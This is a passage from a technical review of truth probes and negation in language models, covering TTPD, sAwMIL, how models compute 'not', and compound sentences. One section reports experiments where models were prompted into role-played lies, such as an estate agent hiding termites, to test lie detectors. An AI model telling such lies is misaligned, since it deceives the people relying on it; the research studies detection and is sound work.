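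It is also important that half of the affirmative training statements and half of the negated ones are true. If most of the negated statements were true, true statements would contain "not" more often than false ones, and the probe would learn to give higher truth scores to sentences with "not".

### Training of Truth and Polarity Direction

Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector on balanced data of this kind and called it TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. Training has four steps:

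1. Fit t_G and t_P by least squares, as described earlier, and keep only t_G.
2. Fit a polarity direction, p, by training a logistic regression to tell affirmative from negated statements. It points from negated to affirmative.
3. Project every training activation onto t_G and p, which reduces the 4,096 numbers of LLaMA3-8B to two.
4. Train a second logistic regression to predict truth from these two numbers.

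The polarity direction is there because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs. Fitting t_G involves subtracting each dataset's mean, but a new statement arrives on its own, with no dataset whose mean could be subtracted, so its score along t_G still includes the general effect of the "not". Here is an example with an exaggerated effect:

| Statement | Score along t_G | Score along p |
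| --- | --- | --- |
| true, affirmative | 3 | 1 |
| false, affirmative | 1 | 1 |
| true, negated | 0.5 | −1 |
| false, negated | −1.5 | −1 |

Within each polarity the true statement has the higher t_G score, but no single cut-off classifies all four statements correctly, because the true negated statement scores below the false affirmative one. The second logistic regression can learn to answer "true" when the t_G score exceeds 0.75 + 1.25 × (score along p). This cut-off is 2 for affirmative statements and −0.5 for negated ones, which classifies all four correctly.

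TTPD's last step adds a multiple of one score to a multiple of the other, so it doesn't use p to flip any answers. Recovering truth from the t_P score would require multiplying it by the polarity. A linear classifier therefore gains little from t_P, even though t_P separates true from false statements very well within each polarity.

### Accuracy on new topics and on lies

Bürger and colleagues compared TTPD with logistic regression, CCS and a mass-mean probe, which they gave a fitted cut-off for fairness. All four methods had access to both affirmative and negated statements, so the comparison is between fitting methods rather than training data. The table gives accuracies in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, with standard deviations across training runs on random samples of the data.

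| Method | Held-out topics | "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | Role-played lies and honest replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 98 ± 1% | 99 ± 1% | 93.8 ± 1.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 90 ± 15% | 92 ± 11% | 79 ± 8% |
| Mass-mean | 92.2 ± 0.4% | – | – | 90.5 ± 1.5% |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4% | – | – | 73 ± 12% |

The first column covers affirmative and negated statements from a topic the probe had not seen. The three methods that use labels score within 2.4 points of each other on these statements, with plain logistic regression slightly ahead. On balanced data the mass-mean direction is nearly the same as t_G, so the 1.7-point gap between the mass-mean probe and TTPD is roughly what the polarity direction adds.

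The methods differ more on sentences unlike the training data. Logistic regression usually did well on the number comparisons, but its results varied a lot between training samples.

The lies come from 26 existing role-play scenarios, each in a version that gives the model a reason to lie and a version that does not. In one scenario an estate agent has to sell a house with a hidden termite problem and a buyer asks about bugs. The model replied four times to each version, which gave 208 replies, and Bürger sorted them by hand:

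| Category | Replies | TTPD | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly truthful | 55 | 97 ± 3% | 91 ± 6% |
| Clear lie | 49 | 91 ± 4% | 57 ± 26% |
| Ambiguous, probably truthful | 23 | 85 ± 2% | 73 ± 16% |
| Ambiguous, probably a lie | 18 | 59 ± 3% | 68 ± 16% |
| Neither, or off the subject | 63 | – | – |

The 93.8% figure therefore comes from 104 replies, half of those the model produced. The ± 1.5 points cover only variation between training runs. The small sample adds a larger uncertainty of about 5 points either way, and probably more because the replies come in groups of four from the same prompt. TTPD's lead over the mass-mean probe is three or four replies. Its lead over logistic regression is much larger, mostly because logistic regression misclassified more lies as honest.

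This is a harder test of negation than templated sentences, because people often lie by denying something. The agent's lie, "Oh, no, I don't know of any bug issues with the property", is a negated sentence, and so is the honest reply in the version without termites. But the accuracies are not reported separately for denials and assertions, so we can't tell whether denials were harder to judge.

The classifiers might also have detected the pressure to lie instead of the lie. To check, Bürger and colleagues looked at honest replies that the model gave despite an incentive to lie. TTPD classified 82% of them as truthful, but there were only six such replies.

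Most of TTPD's remaining errors come from the cut-off. Lies and honest replies separated almost perfectly along t_G, with an AUROC of about 1.00, yet TTPD misclassified about eight replies, nearly all of them lies that it classified as truthful. Along the logistic-regression direction the AUROC was only about 0.86, so the direction itself was at fault. Bürger and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because logistic regression learns the direction and the cut-off together, while TTPD learns the direction first. If so, learning the direction separately helps it generalise but makes the cut-off harder to get right. That is worthwhile for someone who can label a few examples of the new kind of text, since the cut-off is a single number and easy to re-estimate.

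### Is "false" the mirror image of "true"?

All of these methods assume that a false statement is the opposite of a true one. In the equation, a true statement adds t_G and a false one subtracts it. Data with only true and false statements can't contradict this assumption, because the means of two equally large groups always lie on opposite sides of their common mean.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third class for statements that a model can't know to be either true or false. They wrote these statements with invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Negating such a statement leaves it in the same class, because "The city of Staakess is not located in Marbate" is just as unknowable. A probe that always assigns opposite labels to a statement and its negation must mislabel at least one of them.

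Their method, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), also drops the assumption that the final token holds the signal. It treats a statement as a bag of token activations, of which only a few are informative. Training has three stages:

1. Train a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, on whole bags.
2. Use it to pick out the highest-scoring tokens, but only among those that complete the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia." nothing is true or false before "Latvia".
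3. Train an ordinary support vector machine on the individual tokens, with the chosen ones as positive examples.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train three probes this way, one each to separate true, false and unknowable statements from all others, and combine their scores into probabilities. A calibration step called conformal prediction lets the classifier abstain when the evidence doesn't support exactly one answer.

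The tests covered 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Each set had almost as many negated as affirmative statements. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for random ones. The table gives averages over the 16 models, without abstentions.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on word meanings |
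| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Word meanings | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

These scores pool affirmative and negated statements, but the city score is high enough that a large failure on negation is unlikely. If the test statements have the same mixture as the whole dataset, a classifier that got everything else right would score about 0.71 if it guessed on the negated true and false statements, and about 0.42 if it reversed them. For medicines, the same guessing would give about 0.65, so a classifier with the actual score of 0.79 could still be somewhat weak on negation.

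Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then compared the directions for "true" and "false". Exact opposites would have a cosine of −1, but no probe gave that value on any dataset. The directions from sAwMIL were further from being opposites than those from a support vector machine trained only on final tokens. The researchers conclude that models encode truth and falsehood as related concepts rather than as two ends of one axis.

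The setup could produce some of this result. Each direction has to separate its own class from the unknowable statements as well as from the opposite class, and invented names surely change the activations in ways that have nothing to do with falsehood. In sAwMIL, each direction also has to separate the end of a claim from earlier tokens such as "The city of". These shared requirements make the two directions more alike and so less like opposites. The experiment therefore shows that the models do not represent every statement that isn't true as false, which is a good reason to let a probe abstain. It is weaker evidence that they represent true and false statements about familiar facts as anything other than opposites.

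TTPD, one of the baselines, did clearly worse than sAwMIL at sorting statements into the three classes, especially on new topics. But the version in the paper's pseudocode differs from the original recipe. It subtracts one overall mean instead of a mean for each dataset, and it predicts labels from activations, whereas Bürger and colleagues predict activations from labels. This makes it more like an ordinary linear classifier, with no t_P term to model the part of the signal that changes sign under negation. It was also trained on a single topic at a time, where the original used five, so features specific to that topic could enter the truth direction. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about TTPD as Bürger and colleagues designed it.

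The same baseline did much better when Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used the directions to change the models' output. They shifted the activation just before the end of a statement along each direction, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random ending of the same length. The standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL, 0.41 for TTPD and 0.16 for the mass-mean direction.

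### Applying the recipe to fine-tuned models

*Social Priors* uses a probe trained on both polarities to test whether fine-tuned models have absorbed the claims in their training documents or have only learned to repeat them. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of synthetic documents about AI users. Each set described the same tasks but gave users a different typical motive, such as helping others or exploiting them.

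The truth direction was fitted on the original model and applied to the fine-tuned copies without refitting. This works only if fine-tuning leaves the direction roughly where it was, and the high AUROC on held-out statements suggests that it did. In each copy, the direction scored claims from that copy's own documents as more true than claims from the other three sets. This result held when the claims were negated.

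Training the probe on both affirmative and negated statements is important for this use. After a model is fine-tuned on thousands of documents with the same message, that message becomes more probable as text, and perhaps also something the model treats as true. A probe trained only on affirmative statements could confuse the two. Negation reverses how probability relates to truth, at least in the model where Marks and Tegmark measured it, so a direction that has to fit both kinds of statement can't rely on probability. The new claims are still far from the probe's training data, since the motives of AI users are not a fact like the location of a city, and nobody has an independent label for what a fine-tuned model actually holds true.

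### What balanced training does not fix

A recipe can work only if the model has a usable truth signal for negated statements. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by altering Azaria and Mitchell's statements, then training and testing probes on the altered versions. If such a probe fails, the signal has become harder to find, whereas a failure in a transfer test could be due to the training data.

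In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe and a multilayer perceptron both had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements, and negating the statements did not change it. Haller and colleagues conclude that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the trained probe, not the model's representations. But when Haller and colleagues asked the model whether each statement was correct, its answers were less reliable for the negated statements.

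The result does not show that one direction works for both affirmative and negated statements. A probe trained only on negated statements can use t_G − t_P, which would fail on affirmative ones. Also, the earliest layer tested was 16, where probes trained on affirmative statements already transfer to negated ones in this model.

Other alterations lowered the AUROC more. Typos, stray punctuation and unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") lowered it roughly in proportion to how improbable they made the text. Translation into French and Spanish lowered it more than the change in probability would suggest. TTPD's loss on the hand-checked German statements was small, though errors in the machine translations might explain part of the difference. Adding negated statements to the training data would not reduce these losses, because the probes had already trained on the altered text.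 Of the models tested, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct lost its truth signal fastest as the text became less probable. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, the same model transferred best from affirmative to negated statements, so robustness to negation does not imply robustness to unusual wording.

A probe may also have to handle changes other than negation, such as a change in the type of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes transferred poorly between some of these domains, but training on all of them together made up for this, as it did for the kinds of lying mentioned earlier. The angle between a probe's direction and that of a probe trained on the target domain almost entirely predicted how well the first probe transferred (R² = 0.98), once the angle was adjusted for how widely activations vary in each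 direction. Estimating that angle takes labelled examples from the target domain, so without them researchers can't use it to predict whether a probe trained on cities and their negations will work on, say, logical truths.

In the same experiments, directions specific to one domain changed the model's outputs more effectively than general ones. Marks and Tegmark's interventions, described earlier, gave mixed results. Training on both statements and their opposites weakened the direction's influence for number comparisons but strengthened it for cities. Surviving negation is therefore a good reason to trust a probe's classifications, but it does not show which direction works best for changing a model's answers.

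## How do language models compute the meaning of "not"?

When a prompt contains "not", open-weight models mostly build a representation of the alternatives to the negated phrase, so that "not gas" becomes something close to "solid". To a lesser extent, they also suppress words that fit the phrase being negated. The most detailed evidence comes from *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which also found that models often complete negated prompts wrongly, partly because attention in later layers pushes them away from the right answer.

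In these experiments, a model completes a sentence, whereas a truth probe predicts from the model's internal representations whether a finished sentence is true. A model could handle "not" well in one task and badly in the other, and few studies connect the two.

### Suppression and construction

Models can often predict the next word by adding up the effects of earlier words. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" raises the scores of words related to Rome and Italy, "country" raises the scores of country names, and "Italy" gains from both. Addition doesn't work for negation. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the word "amphibian" raises the score of "frog". Because "not" can go with any concept, its own effect can't put "dog" ahead of "frog". The model has to combine "not" with "amphibian" in some way.

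Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model could compute "an animal that is not an amphibian". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the scores of animal words and then lowers those of amphibian words such as "frog" and "newt", which leaves "dog" with a higher score than them. Under the construction hypothesis, the model forms a representation of "not an amphibian", which combines with "animal" to raise the scores of words like "dog" directly. Both would produce the same answer, but inside the model, suppression should leave amphibian words with unusually low scores, while construction should leave words for other animals with high scores.

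Earlier work on models' internals had favoured suppression. Several groups had found attention heads that lower the scores of the words they attend to. (An attention head is one of the parallel units in a layer's attention step, and each head has its own weights for which earlier tokens to read.)

### Sensitive to "not" but often wrong

To test the models, Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 pairs of factual questions by hand and used GPT-4 to double the number to 162. They put each pair into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One negated prompt is "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:", and its positive counterpart has "indeed" in place of "not". Each prompt has a one-word answer, here "dog" for the negated prompt and "frog" for the positive one.

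They then compared the logits of the two answers, which are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. A model is accurate on a negated prompt if "dog" has a higher logit than "frog", and accurate on a positive prompt if "frog" has the higher one. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which replacing "indeed" with "not" moves the gap between the two answers towards "dog", however small the move. Here is an invented example of a model that is sensitive but not accurate:

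| Prompt | Logit of "dog" minus logit of "frog" | Accurate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | −6 | yes |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | −1 | no |

After "indeed", the model gives "frog" about 400 times the probability of "dog". After "not", that ratio falls to less than three, so "not" has a strong effect, but the model still wrongly ranks "frog" above "dog".

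The results for six base models with roughly 7 billion parameters resemble this example. The last two columns concern an intervention that switches off attention in later layers.

| Model | Accuracy, positive prompts | Accuracy, negated prompts | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy with late attention off | Attention off from layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
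| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

High sensitivity is easy to achieve, because any shift in the right direction counts. But the shift isn't a chance result of which answers were chosen. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the answers with random tokens 500 times, the average shift almost never matched the real one. When they accepted several answers to each prompt instead of one, accuracy on negated prompts rose only to between 53% and 64%.

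Kassner and Schütze argued in 2020 that models of that time, such as BERT, don't learn negation properly from raw text. Later studies found that some of those models do react to "not" when they have enough context. These findings are compatible because a model can be sensitive to "not" on nearly every prompt and still give the answer that would be right without it.

### Late-layer shortcut heads

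Zhou and colleagues suspected that some later attention heads respond to the link between "amphibian" and "frog" and make the model more likely to output "frog" whether or not the prompt contains "not". They call these shortcut heads. To test this, they needed a way to switch heads off without disrupting the rest of the model.

The method, attention sinking, uses the fact that heads with no useful role in a prompt tend to attend to the first token, which only marks the start of the text. It restricts a head so that the current token can attend only to the first token and itself. This stops the head from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt but leaves the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) working as usual. The restriction is fairly mild because the last token of these prompts already places 64% to 80% of its attention on those two positions.

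Switching off all attention from a certain layer upwards raised accuracy on negated prompts in every model, by 8 to 21 percentage points. Accuracy on positive prompts had almost reached its normal level by that layer. The later attention therefore does little for positive prompts and lowers accuracy on negated ones.

The gains are somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure the improvement. Even with that layer, each model still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong. Switching off the late attention removed only about a fifth to two fifths of the errors, so shortcut heads cause some of the failures, but something else must cause most of them.

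A comparison with the logit lens suggests that the later MLPs are useful. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer to see which words are most likely at that point, skipping both the later attention and the later MLPs. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy on negated prompts to only 53.6%, compared with 67.8% for attention sinking.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the models' accuracy is near 50% because a bias towards the positive answer partly cancels out correct processing, not because the models are guessing. They tested published intermediate versions of OLMo-2 from several points in its training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early on, then rose again and levelled off. A model that was only guessing wouldn't show that initial fall. The model was also sensitive to negation from an early stage, so the bias and the correct processing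 seem to have developed together.

### From "not" to the answer

Zhou and colleagues traced the correct processing through Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in several steps, with evidence of uneven strength.

The model first has to move information about the "not" to the phrase it applies to. A linear classifier was fitted to tell negated from positive prompts in each pair, using the activation at the last token of that phrase, such as "amphibian", reduced to two dimensions. By layer 4, the classifier was almost perfect on held-out prompts. The embedding of "amphibian" is the same in both prompts, so attention must have brought the information there. The direction that separates the two groups is a polarity direction, though at a different token from the one truth probes usually use. This evidence shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

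Zhou and colleagues tested the next step causally. They took the outputs of the attention step at the final token of a positive prompt and inserted them into the run on its negated twin, a few neighbouring layers at a time. If the model's answer changed from "dog" to "frog", those layers' outputs had been responsible for "dog". They also tried sinking the attention in a few neighbouring layers. Both tests pointed to the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Sinking attention only a few layers later, around layer 17, improved the answers, so attention there harms negation. Sinking it much later made no difference.

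Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the middle layers' attention outputs at the final token. When the prompt said "not gas", the outputs promoted "solid", and when it said "not located near the ocean", they promoted "inland". These words contrast with the negated concepts, as the construction hypothesis predicts. The outputs also suppressed words related to the negated concept, such as "Europeans" and "europe" when the negated phrase was about Europe.

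To count such cases, they gave an annotator, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the ten most strongly raised words from each of layers 10 to 18. For more than 80% of the prompts, it found a word related to the whole negated phrase ("not Y") in at least one layer. For more than 30% of the prompts, it found words related to Y itself among the most strongly lowered words. Both counts peaked at layer 14, where switching off attention also did the most damage.

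In the last step, MLPs turn the constructed representation into specific answers. Zhou and colleagues compared how much each component contributes to the gap between the two answers in the negated and positive runs, and found that the important MLPs lie roughly in layers 17 to 25. To see what these MLPs add, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Some of these directions raise the answer words themselves:

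| Negated phrase | A word raised by middle-layer attention | Words raised by a direction in a later MLP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not gases at room temperature | solid | silver and words for metal |
| not in Asia | America | places in Europe and the USA, such as London and Paris |
| not biodegradable | remaining | plastic and words to do with rubbish |

This is the weakest part of the account. Researchers inspected about 50 directions by hand for each of roughly 20 prompts and found clear cases for 8 prompts, with 13 clear directions in all. For the other prompts, the directions had no clear meaning or the autoencoder's own error accounted for the effect.

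Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction plays the larger part, mostly by comparing the 80% with the 30%, but that comparison is loose. "Not Y" usually covers more words than Y, so the annotator had more chances to find a match. It could also choose among 90 words for each prompt, and we don't know how often it would have found a match in the positive prompts, where there is nothing to construct. The percentages also measure how often each kind of word appears, not how much each kind contributes to the answer. Switching off layer 14 removes both at once, so measuring their shares would take an intervention that removes only one.

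The prompts are also simple in a way that matters for truth probes, because the "not" stands right next to a short phrase and the model hardly has to work out how much of the sentence it covers. In longer sentences, this seems to be harder than noticing the "not". Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, condensed ten worked examples of a task into a single vector and added it to a model's activations on a new sentence without examples. When the task was to pick out the negation word, GPT-J-6B succeeded on about 90% of sentences and Qwen3-4B on about 80%. When the task was to mark which words the negation covers, the success rate was between 0% and 50%, depending on the output format. These percentages count only sentences that the model got right with the ten examples in its prompt. Some of the difference may arise because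 the second task requires longer outputs.

### When a model repeats the answer it should avoid

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, give a different explanation for the failures. They built 105,048 pairs of questions from six existing benchmarks, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". They checked whether a model that had answered the original question correctly changed its answer when the question contained "not" or a similar word.

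The eight models they tested repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 52% and 40%, so the problem is not limited to small open models. Some repeats may be charitable readings, since a person asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" might well suspect a typo.

Yoon and colleagues could examine the internals of only the open models, mainly Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The direct path from the "not" to the final token had little effect. Most of the effect went first to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and from there to the final token. This is causal evidence for the two-stage route that Zhou and colleagues describe. At the final token, the "not" shifted the activation in nearly the same direction whatever the question (an average cosine of 0.85 with the mean shift). Where a model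 had correctly given an alternative, subtracting that direction restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases.

The steps after that vary more. Some attention heads suppressed the original answer by retrieving it less strongly, rather than by actively lowering its score. Other heads raised the scores of every member of the category, such as all cities. Some MLP neurons then raised particular candidates, often the same ones regardless of the original answer. If a model favours Paris, this works when the original answer is Madrid but fails when it is Paris. Gemma-3-12B-IT changed its answer in 53% of cases when its favoured candidate differed from the original answer, and in 34% when they were the same.

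This makes construction look more like a default from the right category than a computed meaning of "not the capital of Spain". The difference may be due to the questions, since "not gas" has a natural opposite in "solid" but "not the capital of Spain" doesn't single out any answer.

Zhou and colleagues think that models process negation soundly but fail when other heads outweigh the result, whereas Yoon and colleagues think that the processing itself is often too weak. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, one head that retrieves the original answer attends to the words that identify it, such as "Spain". When the model succeeded, the share of the head's attention on those words fell from 36% in the plain question to 9% in the negated one. When the model failed, the share fell only from 38% to 17%. Doubling the change that "not" caused in selected MLP neurons altered the answer in 41% of failures.

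A training method from Yoon and colleagues provides further support. It enlarges the shift a model already makes under negation, and does so more when the model is more confident of the original answer. After this training, Gemma-3-12B-IT changed its answer in 97% of cases instead of 58% on questions from the benchmark used for training, and in 85% instead of 47% on the other five benchmarks. The original shift was evidently in a good enough direction but too small. This doesn't rule out shortcut heads, because a larger shift would overcome them too.

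### Negation heads in GPT-2

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for individual heads in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019 that is small enough to examine head by head. They wrote 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates. Their measure, the Negation Effect Score, compares the probability of one target word *t* after the affirmative beginning of a sentence, *a*, and after the negated one, *n*:

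NES = log P(*t* | *a*) − log P(*t* | *n*).

A positive score counts as a failure. By this standard, GPT-2 failed on every sentence about capitals, 60% of sentences about abilities ("can jump" and "cannot jump") and 25% of sentences about who drives which vehicle.

The sign of the score is hard to interpret. If the target is "Paris" and the prompts are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", a positive score means that "Paris" became less likely after "not", as it should. A positive score is a failure only if the target fits the negated sentence, as "Rome" would. Even then, "is not" often leads to words like "a", "the" or "only", so all city names are likely to lose probability, whether or not the model has understood the negation. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two answers in each prompt, so that a loss affecting both cancels out.

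Al Mofael and colleagues located the relevant heads by copying each head's output from the affirmative run into the negated run and measuring the change in the score. Heads in layers 4 to 6 had the largest effects, especially head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4. The team chose the heads using 938 pairs of sentences about abilities and tested them on 402 others. Setting the chosen heads' outputs to zero in the negated run raised the score for all five forms of negation, including "never" and "can't", while zeroing random heads had almost no effect. Replacing the chosen heads' outputs with those from the affirmative run raised the score further.

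The effect nearly vanished on a second dataset, xNot360, which has 360 pairs of more natural sentences. The average score was 0.762 without any intervention, 0.755 with the heads set to zero, and 0.764 with the affirmative outputs copied in. Zeroing the heads had raised the score on the ability sentences, but here it lowered the score by 0.007 on a log scale, a change in probability of less than 1%. Al Mofael and colleagues describe this as a smaller but consistent effect and suggest that the heads act differently in natural text. They also suggest that zeroing the heads slightly harmed the model's handling of negation on xNot360, although a lower score counts as an improvement on their scale.

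A few attention heads in the middle of GPT-2 affect what the model predicts after a negated beginning, at least for sentences about abilities. It is much less clear that these heads compute negation, and the results on xNot360 give little reason to expect them to do so in ordinary text. In the larger models, the important attention is also near the middle of the network.

### Do the same components flip a truth signal?

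Nobody seems to have shown that the components that process "not" in these completion tasks also flip a truth direction when a model reads a statement. Existing experiments either change how a model handles "not" without measuring its representation of truth, or measure that representation without intervening on the attention that carries the "not".

Translation experiments show the clearest control over polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) computed a polarity direction by averaging the difference between a model's activations on negated and affirmative versions of the same sentences. Adding this direction to the activations of affirmative English sentences while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct translated them inserted a negation into 95% of the translations, and subtracting it for negated sentences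 removed the negation from 91%. Random directions usually had no effect. Directions computed from one language also worked in others.

The direction covers more than the word "not". Between them, the six models in the study translated 44 negated Chinese sentences with a word like "unwilling" and no separate "not". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these translations, for example from "unwilling" to "want". However, a model can translate a negation without working out whether the sentence is true.

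Doan and colleagues' work on inference from given sentences comes closer, because their models answered "true" or "false". Besides the combined signals described earlier, they looked for a signal of the claim's polarity alone. In Qwen3-8B, swapping this signal worked best at the end of the claim, where the model gave the required answer in 88% of cases in the hardest control condition, compared with only 13% at the token where the model answers. Swapping the polarity-agreement signal still worked almost perfectly at the answer token. The model therefore seems to process each "not" where it occurs and carry forward mainly whether the polarities agree.

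Doan and colleagues located the agreement signal using sentences with "did not". The signal worked just as well, in at least 98% of cases, with "never", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". Since "failed to" contains no negation word, the signal can't depend on the word "not". But these verdicts did not depend on facts the model has memorised.

For statements of fact, there is a similar gap between what a model represents and what it answers. Laubrock compared probes with answers in two base models, OLMo 2 and the Swiss model Apertus, using *d*′, the distance between the average scores of true and false statements divided by their spread. Zero means no separation, and a negative value means false statements scored higher on average than true ones. The probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly. The models' answers separated them only weakly in OLMo 2 (*d*′ = 0.80)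 and in the wrong order in Apertus (−0.88), and both models answered "False" almost every time. A probe trained on simple statements also put the negated ones in the wrong order, with values of −1.28 and −1.43. Post-training corrected the models' answers.

This resembles what Zhou and colleagues found for completion, where OLMo-2 was sensitive to "not" in 98% of pairs and right in 54%. In both cases the model has the necessary information, but its output doesn't reflect it. Shortcut heads might cause both failures, since a link between Paris and France could push the model towards "True" just as a link between amphibians and frogs pushes it towards "frog". But Laubrock did not check whether the answer to each statement followed the reversed direction, and the bias towards "False" would need a separate explanation. Applying attention sinking to OLMo-2 while it judges negated statements would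 directly test whether shortcut heads are responsible.

We might also expect models to handle the two tasks differently. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model needs some idea of what lies outside the category, so constructing "not an amphibian" helps. To judge "The salmon is not a fish", it could instead check whether the salmon is a fish and reverse the result, without representing any alternative. If t_P represents the truth of the core proposition, its early strength fits the second procedure better.

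It would be straightforward to test in Llama-3.1-8B whether the attention that handles "not" when the model completes sentences also produces the truth signal, because different groups have already located the important attention and the truth directions in versions of that model. The attention at layer 14 lies between the layers where t_G and t_P are balanced and those where t_G dominates. An experimenter could run "The city of Paris is not in France." through the model while sinking the attention around that layer at the full stop, or while blocking the earlier attention that carries "not" to "France". If these components also produce the truth signal, the activation should move from −t_G + t_P to t_G + t_P, the position of the affirmative sentence. If the score along t_G hardly changed, the truth signal would be coming from other components, and the account of how the model completes sentences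 would do little to explain why truth probes reverse.

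## Can a probe trained on simple statements judge "and" and "or"?

Probes trained on simple statements usually rank true "and" sentences above false ones, and they do the same for "or" sentences, though less well on some topics. This doesn't show that they detect whether the whole sentence is true, because a probe that only added up the truth of the two parts would rank both kinds of sentence perfectly while ignoring the connective. None of the studies that report these results appears to have compared its probes with such a rule.

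### Building the compound sentences

Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, made 1,500 "and" sentences by putting pairs of statements about cities into the template "It is the case both that … and that …". Bürger and colleagues used the same template to make 500 sentences for each of the other five topics. Each sentence pairs two statements from the same topic. One false example combines the claims that humans need oxygen to breathe and that the sun revolves around the moon.

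Marks and Tegmark drew the two parts of each "and" sentence independently, making each part true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71) so that both would be true half of the time. If each part were true half of the time, only a quarter of the sentences would be true, and a probe that always answered "false" would score 75%. For "or" sentences, they made each part true with probability 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.29), so that both would be false half of the time.

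Bürger and colleagues built most of their "or" sentences differently. The two halves share a subject, as in "the city of Malacca is in Malaysia or that it is in Vietnam". The first half is true with probability 1/2, the second always names a wrong answer, and the order of the two answers is random. At most one half can therefore be true. The scientific facts have no common template, so for them Bürger and colleagues used two unrelated statements, as Marks and Tegmark had done. The sampling rules produce these mixtures:

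| Sentences | Both parts true | Exactly one true | Neither true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "and" | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| "or", unrelated halves | 9% | 41% | 50% |
| "or", shared subject | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The middle row includes sentences in which both halves are true. These are labelled "true", although many people would take "either … or" to mean that exactly one half is true. A model that interprets the phrase this way would disagree with the label on 9% of the sentences in the row. Sentences whose halves share a subject avoid this problem, but they can't show which interpretation the model uses.

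The shared subject also allows a shortcut. "Either in Malaysia or in Vietnam" is true whenever the right country appears in the sentence, so a signal for close association between the city and a country would be enough to rank all these sentences correctly. Such a signal is one possible reading of t_P.

### Scores that a probe can reach without the connective

Researchers read the activation at the full stop right after the second statement, so a probe might respond mostly to that statement. Suppose it responds only to that statement and always classifies it correctly. On "and" sentences, it is right when both parts are true (50% of sentences) and when the second part is false (29%), so its accuracy is 79%. Its AUROC is also 0.79, because every true sentence and 41% of the false ones get the same high score, and a tie counts as half a success (0.59 + 0.41/2).

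A second simple probe, from the first section, counts how many of a sentence's two parts are true, so it scores each sentence 0, 1 or 2. Its AUROC is 1 on each type of sentence.

| Test sentences | Accuracy using one part | AUROC using one part | AUROC using the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "and" | 79% | 0.79 | 1 |
| "or", unrelated halves | 79% | 0.79 | 1 |
| "or", shared subject | 75% | 0.75 | 1 |

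These figures follow from the sampling probabilities, not from any experiment. A transfer AUROC of 0.75 on "and" sentences is well above chance, but a probe could score higher by ignoring half of every sentence. Even a probe that can't tell "and" from "or" could get a perfect AUROC on each.

The additive probe fails once it has to use the same cut-off for both connectives. Take "Paris is in France" and "Dortmund is in Italy". Joined by "and" they make a false sentence, and joined by "or" a true one, but the score is 1 in both cases. Any cut-off will get one of the two sentences wrong:

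| The probe answers "true" if | Accuracy on "and" | Accuracy on "or", unrelated halves | Accuracy on "or", shared subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both parts are true | 100% | 59% | 50% |
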